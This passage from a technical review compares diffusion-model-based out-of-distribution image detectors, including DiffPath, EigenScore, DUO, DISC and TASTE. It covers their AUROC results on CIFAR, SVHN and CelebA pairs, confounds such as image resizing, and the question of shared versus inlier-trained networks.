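| New subjects | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |

DiffPath-6D has an AUROC of 0.994 on the negatives, where every dog is still a dog, and 0.590 on CIFAR-100.

### The resizing experiment

Heng and colleagues discovered how much a low-level difference can matter when they prepared images for their ImageNet network, which accepts only 64 × 64 pixels. CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged from 32 × 32, and the interpolation blurs them. The CelebA photographs are larger than 64 × 64, so they shrink and stay sharp. Shrinking the faces to 32 × 32 first, as in the protocol described earlier, blurs both sets equally. Heng and colleagues ran DiffPath-6D with and without this correction:

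| Inliers vs outliers | Resized directly to 64 × 64 | Resized with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Average of twelve pairs | 0.942 | 0.850 |

Once both sets are equally blurred, the faces still differ from animals and vehicles as much as before. But the detector now does no better than guessing with CIFAR-10 as the inlier set, and its AUROC falls to 0.807 with the faces as inliers. Without this correction, the average would have come within 0.003 of MSMA's 0.945, and a reader could easily have taken that as evidence that an ImageNet network recognises unfamiliar subjects.

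The effect is so strong because interpolation determines most of the values in an enlarged image. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, but one enlarged from 32 × 32 has only 3,072 free values. Enlarged images therefore have a much lower intrinsic dimension than sharp ones can have, which affects score norms at low noise.

Equal resizing removes one difference between image sets, but others can remain. In tests by Javid and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as the inlier set, DiffPath scored 0.618 on LSUN and 0.911 on iSUN, although both sets are photographs of scenes. A detector that responded to the subject should have scored about the same on both, as EigenScore (0.977 and 0.974) and DUO (0.952 and 0.955) did.

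### Do high noise levels reveal content?

Many papers on diffusion-based detection assume that statistics at low noise reflect texture, while those at high noise reflect layout and content. Goodier and Campbell built their complexity correction on this idea. Part of it follows from simple arithmetic. Averaging over n × n pixels reduces the noise by a factor of n, so a pattern of that size with contrast a stands out from noise of standard deviation γ by a factor of about a·n/γ. With the schedule of Ho and colleagues and a contrast of 0.2, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the factors are:

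| Size of the pattern | t = 10 | t = 50 | t = 300 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 18 | 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.005 |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 74 | 19 | 2.6 | 0.02 |

At t = 300, only the large shape still stands out from the noise, so statistics at that level can't depend much on fine texture. If they depend on the image at all, they must depend on its layout.

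But images with the same layout can have different content. A brown shape on a green background could be a horse, a deer or a sofa in a garden. Some categories also differ mainly in texture. Noise that hides a leopard's spots makes the leopard hard to tell from a lioness, so a detector that ignored low noise levels would lose the best evidence of what the animal is.

At the highest noise levels, nothing of the individual image is left. Javid and colleagues derive what the denoising error then measures. As the noise grows, the average error on outliers minus the average error on inliers tends to

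tr Σ_out − tr Σ_in + ‖μ_out − μ_in‖²

where μ is the average image of each set and tr Σ is the total variance of its pixels. The difference depends only on average brightness, colour and layout, and on how strongly the images vary around that average. Two sets that agree in these respects have the same average error, whatever they depict. The noise levels that supposedly reveal content therefore end up measuring low-level statistics.

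Experiments on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 also contradict the idea that content shows up at high noise. At DUO's best timesteps for this pair, 25 to 50, the noise has a standard deviation of only 5% to 9% of the full pixel range, and the subject of the image is still easy to recognise. SCOPED did much better at timestep 1 than at 300. Shoushtari and colleagues found that EigenScore's result on this pair fell from 0.869 with five timesteps to 0.819 with ten, and that its largest eigenvalue became less informative as the noise increased.

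### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Because of its shared source, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 is the best available test of semantic novelty among the usual pairs. These are the results for the detectors covered so far, in both directions where available:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | 0.521 | – | Heng and colleagues |
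| MSMA | 0.615 | – | Heng and colleagues |
| DiffPath-6D | 0.590 | – | Heng and colleagues |
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.475 | Javid and colleagues |
| SCOPED | 0.553 | 0.446 | Javid and colleagues |
| GEPC | 0.582 | 0.427 | Javid and colleagues |
| Denoising error | 0.601 | 0.524 | Javid and colleagues |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | Javid and colleagues |
| EigenScore, tuned on outliers | 0.884 | 0.652 | Shoushtari and colleagues |
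| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | Javid and colleagues |

EigenScore and DUO perform far better than the other methods, and the difference between the two is well within sampling error. Both measure how strongly the network responds to small changes in the noisy image. Training the network on the inlier set can't fully explain their lead, because MSMA and the denoising error also use a network trained that way. DUO allows a cleaner comparison because it computes both the denoising error and this sensitivity from one network. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the denoising error alone scores 0.601 and the sensitivity alone scores 0.861.

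A simple difference in complexity is unlikely to explain their success, because the likelihood bound and the score norm both respond to complexity and neither gets above 0.615 on this pair.

Javid and colleagues looked for a more direct link to content. They grouped familiar images into ten clusters by their activations at DUO's chosen layer in the CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they checked whether the input changes that affected the layer most also moved the image from one cluster towards another. The link was stronger than for random combinations of the layer's values. This fits the idea that the network can't clearly assign an unfamiliar image to one group of familiar images. But the clustering algorithm had no class labels, so it may have grouped images partly by background or colour.

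### Why the reverse direction is harder

With CIFAR-100 as the inlier set, EigenScore and DUO drop to about 0.65, most likely because CIFAR-100 covers much of what CIFAR-10 contains. CIFAR-100 has no class called "truck" or "dog", but it has pickup trucks, buses, wolves and foxes, so the network's training data includes very similar pictures. In contrast, CIFAR-10 has nothing like the flowers, fruit and furniture in CIFAR-100.

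To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on outliers with no counterpart among the inliers and 0.5 on the rest. Its overall AUROC would be 0.88 if 16% of the outliers had a counterpart, and 0.65 if 67% did. These proportions are plausible for the two directions, though nobody has measured them. The amount of training data per class may also contribute, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000.

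The other detectors' results suggest that they barely respond to an image's subject. Suppose a statistic has the same average on both sets but is slightly more spread out on CIFAR-100. A calibration model fitted to CIFAR-10 would then rate the CIFAR-100 images as slightly unusual, one fitted to CIFAR-100 would rate the CIFAR-10 images as slightly too ordinary, and the two AUROCs would add up to 1. The sums are 1.00 for SCOPED, 1.01 for GEPC and 1.03 for DiffPath. They are 1.52 for EigenScore and 1.53 for DUO, so these two rate each set as unfamiliar after training on the other.

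### Comparison with classifier-based detectors

Classifier-based detectors have an advantage on near pairs because the classifier has already learned features that separate one subject from another. Heng and colleagues compared DiffPath-6D with four such detectors on two tasks from OpenOOD, a public benchmark. In the first, CIFAR-10 is the inlier set and the outliers come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. In the second, TinyImageNet is the inlier set and the outliers come from SSB-hard and NINCO, two sets chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet.

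| Detector | CIFAR-10 as inliers | TinyImageNet as inliers |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.907 | 0.816 |
| VIM | 0.887 | 0.787 |
| KLM | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| DICE | 0.783 | 0.818 |
| DiffPath-6D | 0.607 | 0.845 |

KNN uses the distance from an image to its nearest neighbours among the training images, measured using the classifier's features. It beats DiffPath by 0.30 on the first task. Heng and colleagues suggest that training a classifier forces it to learn the fine details that distinguish classes, while a generative model is trained to fit the data as a whole. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the classifiers need labelled images and DiffPath doesn't.

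DiffPath's lead on the second task is harder to interpret. Its network was trained on ImageNet, the source of the TinyImageNet images, which may have helped. The outliers come from other collections, so they may also have been prepared differently. Without a control like the resizing experiment, the result is weak evidence that DiffPath detects new subjects.

On the first task, DiffPath-6D with the same ImageNet network scores 0.580 on CIFAR-100 alone, so if the average of 0.607 gives both outlier sets equal weight, it must score about 0.63 on TinyImageNet. Javid and colleagues report 0.993 for DiffPath on CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet, using a CelebA network and resizing all images to 32 × 32. They conclude that DiffPath's statistic is particularly effective for this shift. A difference in resizing is a more likely explanation, since the same DiffPath set-up scores only 0.554 on CIFAR-100.

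This also affects averages over near pairs. In that comparison, DiffPath averages 0.754 over four such pairs, close to EigenScore's 0.794. But its average combines two nearly perfect results on TinyImageNet with two close to chance on the CIFAR sets.

### DISC: telling kinds of shift apart

One response to the problem is to report what kind of difference an image shows, as well as how novel it is. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) presents DISC, which aims to do this for cases where the right response depends on the kind of shift. For example, a noisy image may need cleaning, a corrupted one should be discarded, and a new species may be a reason to retrain the classifier.

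They first showed that ordinary novelty scores don't distinguish between kinds of unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, they ran several classifier-based detectors on butterflies, handwritten digits, flipped CIFAR-10 images, and images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. Each group had higher novelty scores than the familiar images, but the groups' scores overlapped heavily. Neither a clustering algorithm nor a small neural network could reliably identify an image's group from its score.

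A theorem in the paper shows more generally that, for almost any statistic that reduces an image to one number, different distributions of images can give exactly the same distribution of values. For example, suppose points in the plane follow a standard normal distribution and the statistic is their distance from the centre. Selecting only the points in the right half of the plane, or only those in the upper half, gives two new distributions of points. These differ from the original and from each other, but all three have the same distribution of distances.

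The theorem shows that one number is too few, and the same proof works for any list of numbers that leaves part of the image undetermined. Whether a longer list helps in practice depends on which statistics it includes.

DISC compares images at several noise levels during denoising, using similarity measures that include SSIM, which compares local structure, and LPIPS, which compares features that a pretrained network extracts. In an example with a network trained on butterflies, SSIM separated flipped and partly blacked-out butterflies from normal ones. LPIPS fell sharply for CIFAR images but stayed comparatively stable for the blacked-out butterflies, and this contrast grew at later timesteps. Together, the two measures can distinguish a damaged butterfly from a picture of something else.

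MSMA and DiffPath-6D also compute several numbers per image, but their calibration models reduce these to one density. DISC keeps all of them as a description of the image. In the 2026 conference version, Jaziri and colleagues report that DISC matches or outperforms leading detectors on image and tabular benchmarks and identifies the type of shift. However, a classifier trained on known types of shift can't identify a new one. Clustering can group unfamiliar images without examples, but a person still has to work out what each group has in common.

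### Diffusion densities on a classifier's features

Another response is to keep the density but compute it over a classifier's features instead of pixels. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* passes each image through a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and trains a diffusion model to learn the distribution of the values from the classifier's second-to-last layer. The diffusion model adds noise to these values rather than to the image.

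The paper tests two novelty scores based on the probability-flow path. The first is the log density of the features, computed by following the path to the noise and adding up how much it expands or compresses the surrounding space. The second uses only the end point and asks how probable it is under the Gaussian noise distribution. In both cases, a low value means novel:

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
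|---|---|---|
| Log density of the features | 0.869 | 0.731 |
| Log density of the end point | 0.885 | 0.722 |

Likelihood was close to guessing when the diffusion model worked on pixels. On a classifier's features, it does as well as EigenScore and DUO in the first direction and better in the second. This result is not due to the diffusion model alone, because the classifier learned from labels, while EigenScore and DUO work without them.

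The paper also explains that ranking by low inlier density is optimal if the outliers are uniformly distributed. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible ranking uses the ratio of the outlier density to the inlier density, and uniformly distributed outliers make the numerator constant.

In pixel space, however, uniformly distributed images look like television static. Pixel likelihood is therefore the ideal detector for static, but the theorem doesn't cover how well it detects house numbers. Assuming uniform outliers may be more reasonable in a classifier's feature space, but the paper doesn't show that the assumption holds there.

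The assumption also depends on the choice of coordinates, because density does. Suppose a positive quantity x has density e^(−x). The density is 0.90 at x = 0.1 and 0.37 at x = 1, so 1 looks more novel. On a logarithmic scale, the same data have density x·e^(−x), which is 0.09 at x = 0.1 and 0.37 at x = 1, so 0.1 looks more novel. The choice of features therefore affects which inputs count as novel.

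### TASTE: does the shift matter to the classifier?

A shift can be large and harmless, or small and damaging. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, therefore look for shifts that affect a given classifier. Let f be one of the classifier's outputs, such as the probability of a class. Their statistic combines the derivatives of f with the score from a diffusion model:

L(x) = tr ∇²f(x) + ∇ log p(x) · ∇f(x)

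For familiar inputs, L averages zero, which follows from the same integration by parts as the identity behind SCOPED. In fact, choosing f = log p turns this statement into SCOPED's identity. For inputs from another distribution q, the average is

E[L] = −E[∇f · ∇ log(q/p)]

The last gradient describes the shift, and ∇f describes which inputs the classifier is sensitive to. The average is large only if the two gradients align.

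For example, let the familiar data be standard normal in the plane and let f(x) = x₁ − x₂, so the statistic is L(x) = x₂ − x₁. Shifting the data by (1, 1) leaves the averages of f and L unchanged, while shifting them by (1, −1) changes the average of L from 0 to −2. The average squared score norm rises from 2 to 4 in both cases, so a detector based on it can't distinguish the harmless shift from the harmful one. In a similar experiment, Kozyra and Reinert shifted the data in different directions. The prediction error and the TASTE statistic both peaked in the direction the model was sensitive to, while a density-based score stayed nearly constant.

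For images, f is the probability of the class that the classifier predicts. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the derivatives of f at the clean image and the score at a noised copy. The two no longer match exactly, and Kozyra and Reinert treat the mismatch as an error in the score.
2. Combine them into L, and subtract the average of L on familiar images to remove any constant bias.
3. Flag the image if the result is far from zero in either direction.

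The statistic is a sum over pixels, so it can also produce a map of where in the image the shift matters. Kozyra and Reinert tested it on distorted digits and on altered versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report that it closely tracked the classifier's loss of accuracy and was competitive with established detectors, though the gains depended on the kind of shift.

The published threshold for step 3 has a small problem. It is the value that a chosen share of familiar images exceed, but the test compares it with absolute values. If the original values are distributed symmetrically around zero, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gives 10%.

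A more serious weakness is that TASTE may miss confident mistakes, which are the ones people want novelty detectors to catch. A probability close to 1 hardly changes with the input. At 0.9999, its derivatives are about 2,500 times smaller than at 0.5, for the same sensitivity before conversion to a probability. If the classifier labels a house number as a truck with a probability close to 1, L is therefore likely to be close to zero, as it is for a truck labelled correctly with high confidence.

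### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach is misconceived, at least for detectors built on classifiers. Such detectors test whether an image has unusual features or whether the classifier is uncertain about its label, which is not the same as testing whether the image comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained only to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck, because it never had to learn what makes a dog different from both. It can also be uncertain about a genuine but ambiguous picture of a truck.

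To support this, they trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the outliers. Dogs and cats had very similar features, and a standard measure of distance from the familiar classes had an AUROC of 0.537. They also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. Even a linear classifier trained on both inlier and outlier features couldn't fully separate them on the harder outlier sets.

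Li and colleagues conclude that no detector could do so with those features. This is too strong, since a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. If the inliers form a ring with the outliers in the middle, no straight line separates them, but a density estimate easily does. Diffusion densities on features could therefore exceed this supposed upper limit, though they can't tell a dog from a cat where the two have identical features.

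Most of the detectors in the earlier sections don't use a classifier, so the argument about missing features applies less directly to them. A diffusion model has to reproduce the whole image, so it has to learn what a dog looks like even if no label depends on it. But it is trained to predict pixels accurately, and a small detail that identifies an animal contributes little to the error. Li and colleagues argue that generative models, including diffusion models, have limitations of their own and are not well suited to principled detection. Most diffusion-based detectors do poorly on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, which supports this view, but the results of EigenScore and DUO suggest that a trained network can contain more information about an image's subject than its likelihood or denoising error reflects.

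Another part of the objection applies to every detector. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one outlier set made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing the outliers. Choosing noise levels for a diffusion-based detector presents the same problem.

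Li and colleagues want detectors to determine whether an image comes from a different distribution, but for a single image the answer also depends on which other distributions are possible, and it is not definite until somebody specifies them. Suppose 1% of inputs are outliers, and an image has a density of 1 under the inlier distribution. If its density under the outlier distribution is 10, the chance that it is an outlier is about 9%. If that density is 0.1, the chance is 0.1%.

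DISC, feature densities and TASTE can each be read as a partial answer to the question of what should count as novel. DISC lets the user decide which differences matter, a feature density treats inputs as novel if their classifier features are unusual, and TASTE counts only differences that affect the classifier's output. If a detector has no explicit definition of novelty, its implicit definition depends on the benchmark used to choose it. For example, a researcher who picks the statistic that works best on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN has in effect decided that plain images are novel.

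## One model for many in-distribution sets

MSMA, EigenScore and DUO require training a new network for each inlier set. DiffPath, SCOPED and GEPC can reuse one network, trained on a fixed base set, for every inlier set and refit only the calibration model. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as the inliers, refitting DiffPath takes 500,000 calls to the diffusion network.

With a shared network, only the calibration data define what is familiar. The network turns each image x into a few numbers f(x), and f does not depend on which images are the inliers. A detector can therefore use a network trained on faces even when it treats house numbers as familiar and faces as novel. Heng and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhisheng Xiao and colleagues, who took the same approach to detecting outliers with the features of a single discriminative model.

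### What the detector needs from a shared network

The argument for DiffPath assumes that the network maps kinds of image it wasn't trained on to nearly Gaussian noise, that its statistics are similar for images from the same set, and that these statistics differ between sets.

The evidence for the first premise is that the end points of such paths look like noise, but visual inspection is a weak test. The average of 3,072 independent standard normal values has a standard deviation of 0.018, so an end point with an average of 0.1 would be more than five standard deviations from zero and still look like noise.

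The detector doesn't depend on this premise. In the earlier Gaussian example, the fixed model separated shifted images from unshifted ones because it didn't turn the shifted ones into standard Gaussian noise.

How similar the statistics are within a set depends on how varied the set is. Suppose a statistic is normally distributed on both the inliers and the outliers, with means of 0 and 2. If the standard deviation is 1 in both sets, a calibration model fitted to the inliers gives an AUROC of 0.86. If the standard deviation is 4 in both, the AUROC falls to 0.54.

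DiffPath performed better when the inlier images were more alike. In tests with four different base sets, its average AUROC was between 0.958 and 0.992 with SVHN's house numbers as the inlier set, but only between 0.669 and 0.830 with CIFAR-10, whose photographs of animals and vehicles vary much more. The comparison with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, lowers the CIFAR-10 averages, but without it they still range only from 0.699 to 0.910.

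The third premise fails completely if f has the same distribution on two sets, because no calibration model can then separate them, however many inliers the designer collects. This happens for DiffPath-1D with CIFAR-10 and its photographic negatives. Training a new network on the inliers changes f and might make the two distributions differ.

A detector can also fail when the statistics do differ, because the calibration model is fitted only to the inliers. The result can depend on which set is familiar, as with SVHN and CelebA in the 2026 comparison. With the ImageNet network, DiffPath-6D scores 0.807 on CelebA vs CIFAR-10 but 0.502 in the other direction. If the distributions of the six statistics were known for both sets, ranking images by the ratio of the two densities would score at least 0.807 in both directions.

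### DiffPath with different base sets

Heng and colleagues ran DiffPath-6D with networks trained on four base sets and with an untrained network, whose weights were random. The table gives the average AUROC for each inlier set, for all twelve pairs, and for the six pairs that don't involve CelebA. MSMA trains a separate network for each inlier set:

| Base set | CIFAR-10 inliers | SVHN inliers | CelebA inliers | All twelve pairs | Six pairs without CelebA |
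|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.830 | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.931 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.724 | 0.969 | 0.866 | 0.853 | 0.888 |
| ImageNet | 0.695 | 0.958 | 0.899 | 0.850 | 0.857 |
| SVHN | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.853 | 0.838 | 0.861 |
| None (untrained) | 0.403 | 0.605 | 0.495 | 0.501 | 0.503 |
| MSMA, separate networks | 0.890 | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.945 | 0.918 |

One network trained on faces comes within 0.014 of MSMA's three networks, but most of its lead over networks trained on other base sets comes from the six pairs that include faces. It averages 0.979 on those pairs, while the next-best network, trained on ImageNet, averages 0.844. On the other six pairs, the four trained networks are within about 0.03 of each other, and the CIFAR-10 network is slightly ahead.

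The largest gain is on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, where the CelebA network scores 0.897 and the other three score about 0.5. The faces are the outliers in this test, so the CelebA network was trained on the kind of image the detector must reject. A designer can't arrange this without knowing the outliers in advance. Heng and colleagues suggest that CelebA images are particularly hard to distinguish from others, but that can't be the whole explanation, because MSMA scores 1.000 on the same pair with a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

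In the same results, training DiffPath's network on the inliers helps a little on most pairs. Using the CIFAR-10 network for CIFAR-10 inliers, the SVHN network for SVHN and the CelebA network for CelebA gives an average of 0.905 over the twelve pairs, compared with 0.931 for the CelebA network alone. The matched average is lower only because of CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, where the CelebA network was trained on the outlier dataset, which can help DiffPath a lot. Without that pair, the matched networks average 0.943 and the CelebA network 0.934.

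ImageNet covers far more subjects than CelebA, but the network trained on it did no better on average than the one trained on CIFAR-10. This is only weak evidence against broad base sets, because the ImageNet network works at 64 × 64 pixels and the others at 32 × 32. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are enlarged for the ImageNet network, which leaves them blurred, unlike most of its training photographs. A fair test of breadth would train both networks at the same resolution.

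The untrained network's AUROC averages 0.501, which is close to chance, but individual results range from 0.31 to 0.693. Three pairs of datasets appear in both directions, and each pair's two AUROCs add up to 1.003. For example, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN has 0.338 and the reverse has 0.665. The calibration models therefore seem to rank the images in nearly the same order whichever dataset they describe, so low AUROCs in one direction offset high ones in the other when averaged. Training is clearly necessary, but an average near 0.5 doesn't mean that random features contain no information about the images.

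### Weighting errors by structural similarity

Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (2025), kept DiffPath's shared network but changed what the detector measures. "Zero-shot" means that the network never trains on the inlier set, although the calibration model still needs inliers. Their detector, DiffPathV2, works as follows:

1. At each timestep, compute the squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise, separately for each pixel.
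2. Add up the predicted noise over all timesteps and compare the sum with the original image using SSIM. This gives each pixel a similarity value, which is 1 where the local structure is identical and about 0 where it is unrelated.
3. Raise the errors to the first, second and third powers, add each up over the timesteps, and multiply each pixel's total by 1 − SSIM. Do the same for the change in the error from one timestep to the next.
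4. Add up the results over all pixels. This gives six numbers, and a Gaussian mixture fitted to the inliers' numbers serves as the calibration model.

It is unclear how this design gets its two noise arrays. The paper's text describes ordinary noising, where the true noise is known, but its algorithm takes both arrays from DDIM inversion, which mixes no random noise into the image. Abdi and colleagues want the weighting to emphasise places where the noise prediction may be poor, but it seems to work against this. A prediction that still contains traces of the image is poor, yet it gets a lower weight because it resembles the image more. At an SSIM of 0.6, an error counts 40% as much as it would at an SSIM of 0.

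They tested the errors and the weighting separately, using a CelebA network:

| Statistic | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CelebA vs Textures | Average of twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPath-6D | 0.590 | 0.910 | 0.999 | 0.931 |
| DiffPath-6D, weighted | 0.589 | 0.921 | 0.636 | 0.800 |
| Errors, unweighted | 0.527 | 0.934 | 0.999 | 0.930 |
| Errors, weighted (DiffPathV2) | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.946 |

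The paper reports the last average as 0.949, but the twelve results average 0.946, almost the same as MSMA's 0.945. The improvement over DiffPath depends on one pair, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. Without it, DiffPathV2 averages 0.942 and DiffPath 0.962.

The AUROC of 0.994 on that pair is doubtful. No other diffusion-based detector described so far exceeds 0.89 there, and the value falls to 0.001 when a network trained on ImageNet replaces the CelebA network. At 0.001, the calibration model rates nearly every CIFAR-100 image as more typical of CIFAR-10 than nearly every real CIFAR-10 image. The CIFAR-100 images would have to lie in the model's densest region, which holds about 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and this is hard to believe when the two sets come from the same source.

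ITD, another detector in the paper, shows the same pattern. It computes a likelihood from a diffusion model, and Abdi and colleagues re-implemented it with the same preprocessing. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, it scores 1.000 with the ImageNet network and 0.000 with the CelebA network, while the diffusion likelihood in the 2024 comparison scored 0.521. With SVHN as the inlier set and the ImageNet network, ITD scores 0.012 against CIFAR-10 and 0.579 against CIFAR-100, while the 2024 likelihood scored 0.990 and 0.992.

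A difference in how the test prepared CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images could explain these results. But this difference should also have affected the unweighted errors, which hardly separate the two sets, so the cause remains uncertain. When Javid and colleagues tested DiffPathV2 with another CelebA network, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 was 0.535. On the nine pairs that both papers share, its average AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.889.

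Abdi and colleagues conclude that a more varied base set isn't always better, since DiffPathV2's average drops to 0.760 with the ImageNet network. Nearly all of this drop comes from the four pairs with CIFAR-10 as the inlier set, which include the suspicious result. The comparison also has the same difference in image size as DiffPath's. It therefore adds little to the evidence that faces make a better base set than ImageNet.

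### Diverse training data in robot control

Barkley and colleagues tested SCOPED on simulated robots, where it's less obvious what should count as familiar. Each input is one transition, which consists of the robot's observation, its action, its next observation and the reward it received. An unfamiliar transition could come from a robot with a different task, or from one that learned the same task differently.

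On the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks, SCOPED had an AUROC of 1.000 in all ten tests. Six compared tasks with the same physics but different rewards, such as a humanoid that stands and one that walks. Since the reward is part of each input, it may have helped SCOPED tell the tasks apart. The other four compared two training runs of the same task, with the same reward function. The controllers acted without randomness in these tests, which probably confined each run to its own narrow range of movements and made detection easier.

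The D4RL benchmark gave less uniform results. It contains data from four kinds of controller:

- Random data come from an untrained controller.
- Medium data come from a partly trained controller, with about a third of an expert's performance.
- Expert data come from a fully trained controller.
- Medium-replay data contain everything the medium controller did during its training, from its first attempts onwards.

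Medium-replay is the most diverse of the four datasets, but the detectors trained on it were consistently weaker for two of the three robots, Hopper and Walker. For the third, Ant, the diverse data helped only in some tests. Barkley and colleagues suggest that the replay data mix in noisy, inconsistent movements, while expert data cover a broad but coherent range. They compare this to the finding that a more diverse base set of images doesn't always give a better detector.

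But these tests have no separate inlier set; they vary the training data and the outliers. A more diverse base set is therefore also a more diverse inlier set, which is another reason detection gets harder. Medium-replay data include attempts from late in training, when the controller was almost the medium controller. If those attempts count as familiar, medium data are largely familiar too.

A small study by Javid and colleagues with DUO shows how strong this effect is. They used networks trained on the inlier data and judged short stretches of movement instead of single transitions:

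| Simulated robot | Medium inliers vs medium-replay | Medium-replay inliers vs medium |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.869 | 0.513 |
| Hopper | 0.991 | 0.579 |
| Walker2d | 0.940 | 0.516 |

DUO detects the early, clumsy attempts when the inliers are only medium data. When the sets are swapped, it does little better than guessing, because the medium data resemble part of the inlier set. SCOPED's weaker results with medium-replay data may have the same cause, so they don't show that a diverse base set is worse for a shared detector. Testing that would require changing only the base set and keeping the inliers and outliers fixed, as in DiffPath's experiment.

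### The case for training on the inliers

EigenScore and DUO use networks trained on the inliers, partly because their theory requires it. With a network trained on faces, the posterior covariance would describe the faces that fit a noisy input, even if the inliers were house numbers.

Shoushtari and colleagues also object that unfamiliar images can have either larger or smaller score norms than familiar ones. DiffPath's two-sided calibration model already handles both cases, but EigenScore's one-sided test could fail with a shared network. If a network trained on CelebA faces were used with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, the faces would probably have smaller eigenvalues than the CIFAR-10 images, because the network models faces best. EigenScore would then rank the faces as more familiar.

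The 2026 comparison by Javid and colleagues includes detectors of both kinds. DDPM-OOD and LMD are the two methods that repair a damaged image. On three of the twelve pairs, faces are the inliers, so the shared CelebA network has trained on the inliers too. The table therefore also gives the average over the other nine:

| Detector | Network trained on | Twelve pairs | Nine pairs without face inliers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
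|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | Inliers | 0.897 | 0.862 | 0.876 |
| EigenScore | Inliers | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.880 |
| DDPM-OOD | Inliers | 0.817 | 0.774 | 0.618 |
| DiffPathV2 | CelebA | 0.810 | 0.751 | 0.535 |
| DiffPath | CelebA | 0.784 | 0.716 | 0.554 |
| LMD | Inliers | 0.771 | 0.730 | 0.601 |

The best detectors train on the inliers, and DUO's lead over DiffPathV2 grows from 0.087 to 0.111 without the pairs that have face inliers. But inlier training alone doesn't explain their success. LMD also trains on the inliers, yet it has a lower average than DiffPathV2, and neither LMD nor DDPM-OOD does well on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. DUO and EigenScore differ from the shared detectors in both statistic and network, so the table can't show how much each difference contributes.

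DiffPath, which uses a shared network, does much better than the other methods on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, scoring 0.887 against 0.544 for DUO and 0.427 for EigenScore. As on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, the shared network has trained on the outliers. This suggests that a base set extending beyond the inliers may help the network respond to properties of unfamiliar images that an inlier-trained network never had to learn. The advantage isn't reliable, since DiffPathV2 uses the same network and scores only 0.513.

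One could separate the effects of the network and the statistic by running DUO with a single CelebA network on every inlier set. Selecting layers, choosing noise levels and calibrating require only inlier images, and Javid and colleagues use 500, so these steps could be repeated for each set without training another network. However, this would violate the assumption of an ideal denoiser for the inliers, so their theorems would no longer apply. DUO's one-sided score might also rank CelebA images as familiar when they are outliers.

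### Large pretrained models and specialised images

The shared networks in these image experiments are small by current standards. Abdi and colleagues call theirs a generative foundation model, but the version that works best was trained only on faces at 32 × 32 pixels. Large text-to-image models are trained on a far wider range of images. Javid and colleagues propose extending DUO to foundation diffusion models with only light calibration or adaptation, to avoid training a network for each inlier set. Their closest test uses an ImageNet network, but ImageNet is also the inlier set in that test.

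Many recent image generators use flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity instead of a noise prediction. This is no obstacle to using them as detectors. In the usual version, the noised image lies on a straight line between the clean image and the noise:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

The network predicts the average velocity v = E[ε − x_0 | x_t]. Adding (1 − t) · v to x_t cancels the clean image and leaves the noise prediction:

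ε_θ = x_t + (1 − t) · v

For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.7 at t = 0.5 and the predicted velocity is 0.4, the noise prediction is 0.9 and the denoised pixel is x_t − t · v = 0.5. The pixel's value of 0.7 is halfway between the two, as it should be at t = 0.5. A detector can therefore compute score norms, denoising errors and the DiffPath statistics from a flow-matching model without retraining it.

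Many large generators work on compressed images, and the compression can remove fine detail that statistics at low noise depend on heavily. Small images have to be enlarged to fit the model, which can create the same misleading differences in blur as in DiffPath's resizing experiment. In a text-to-image model, the noise prediction also depends on a prompt. An empty prompt would be the closest equivalent to an unconditional network, while a description of the inliers would add information that the other detectors don't have.

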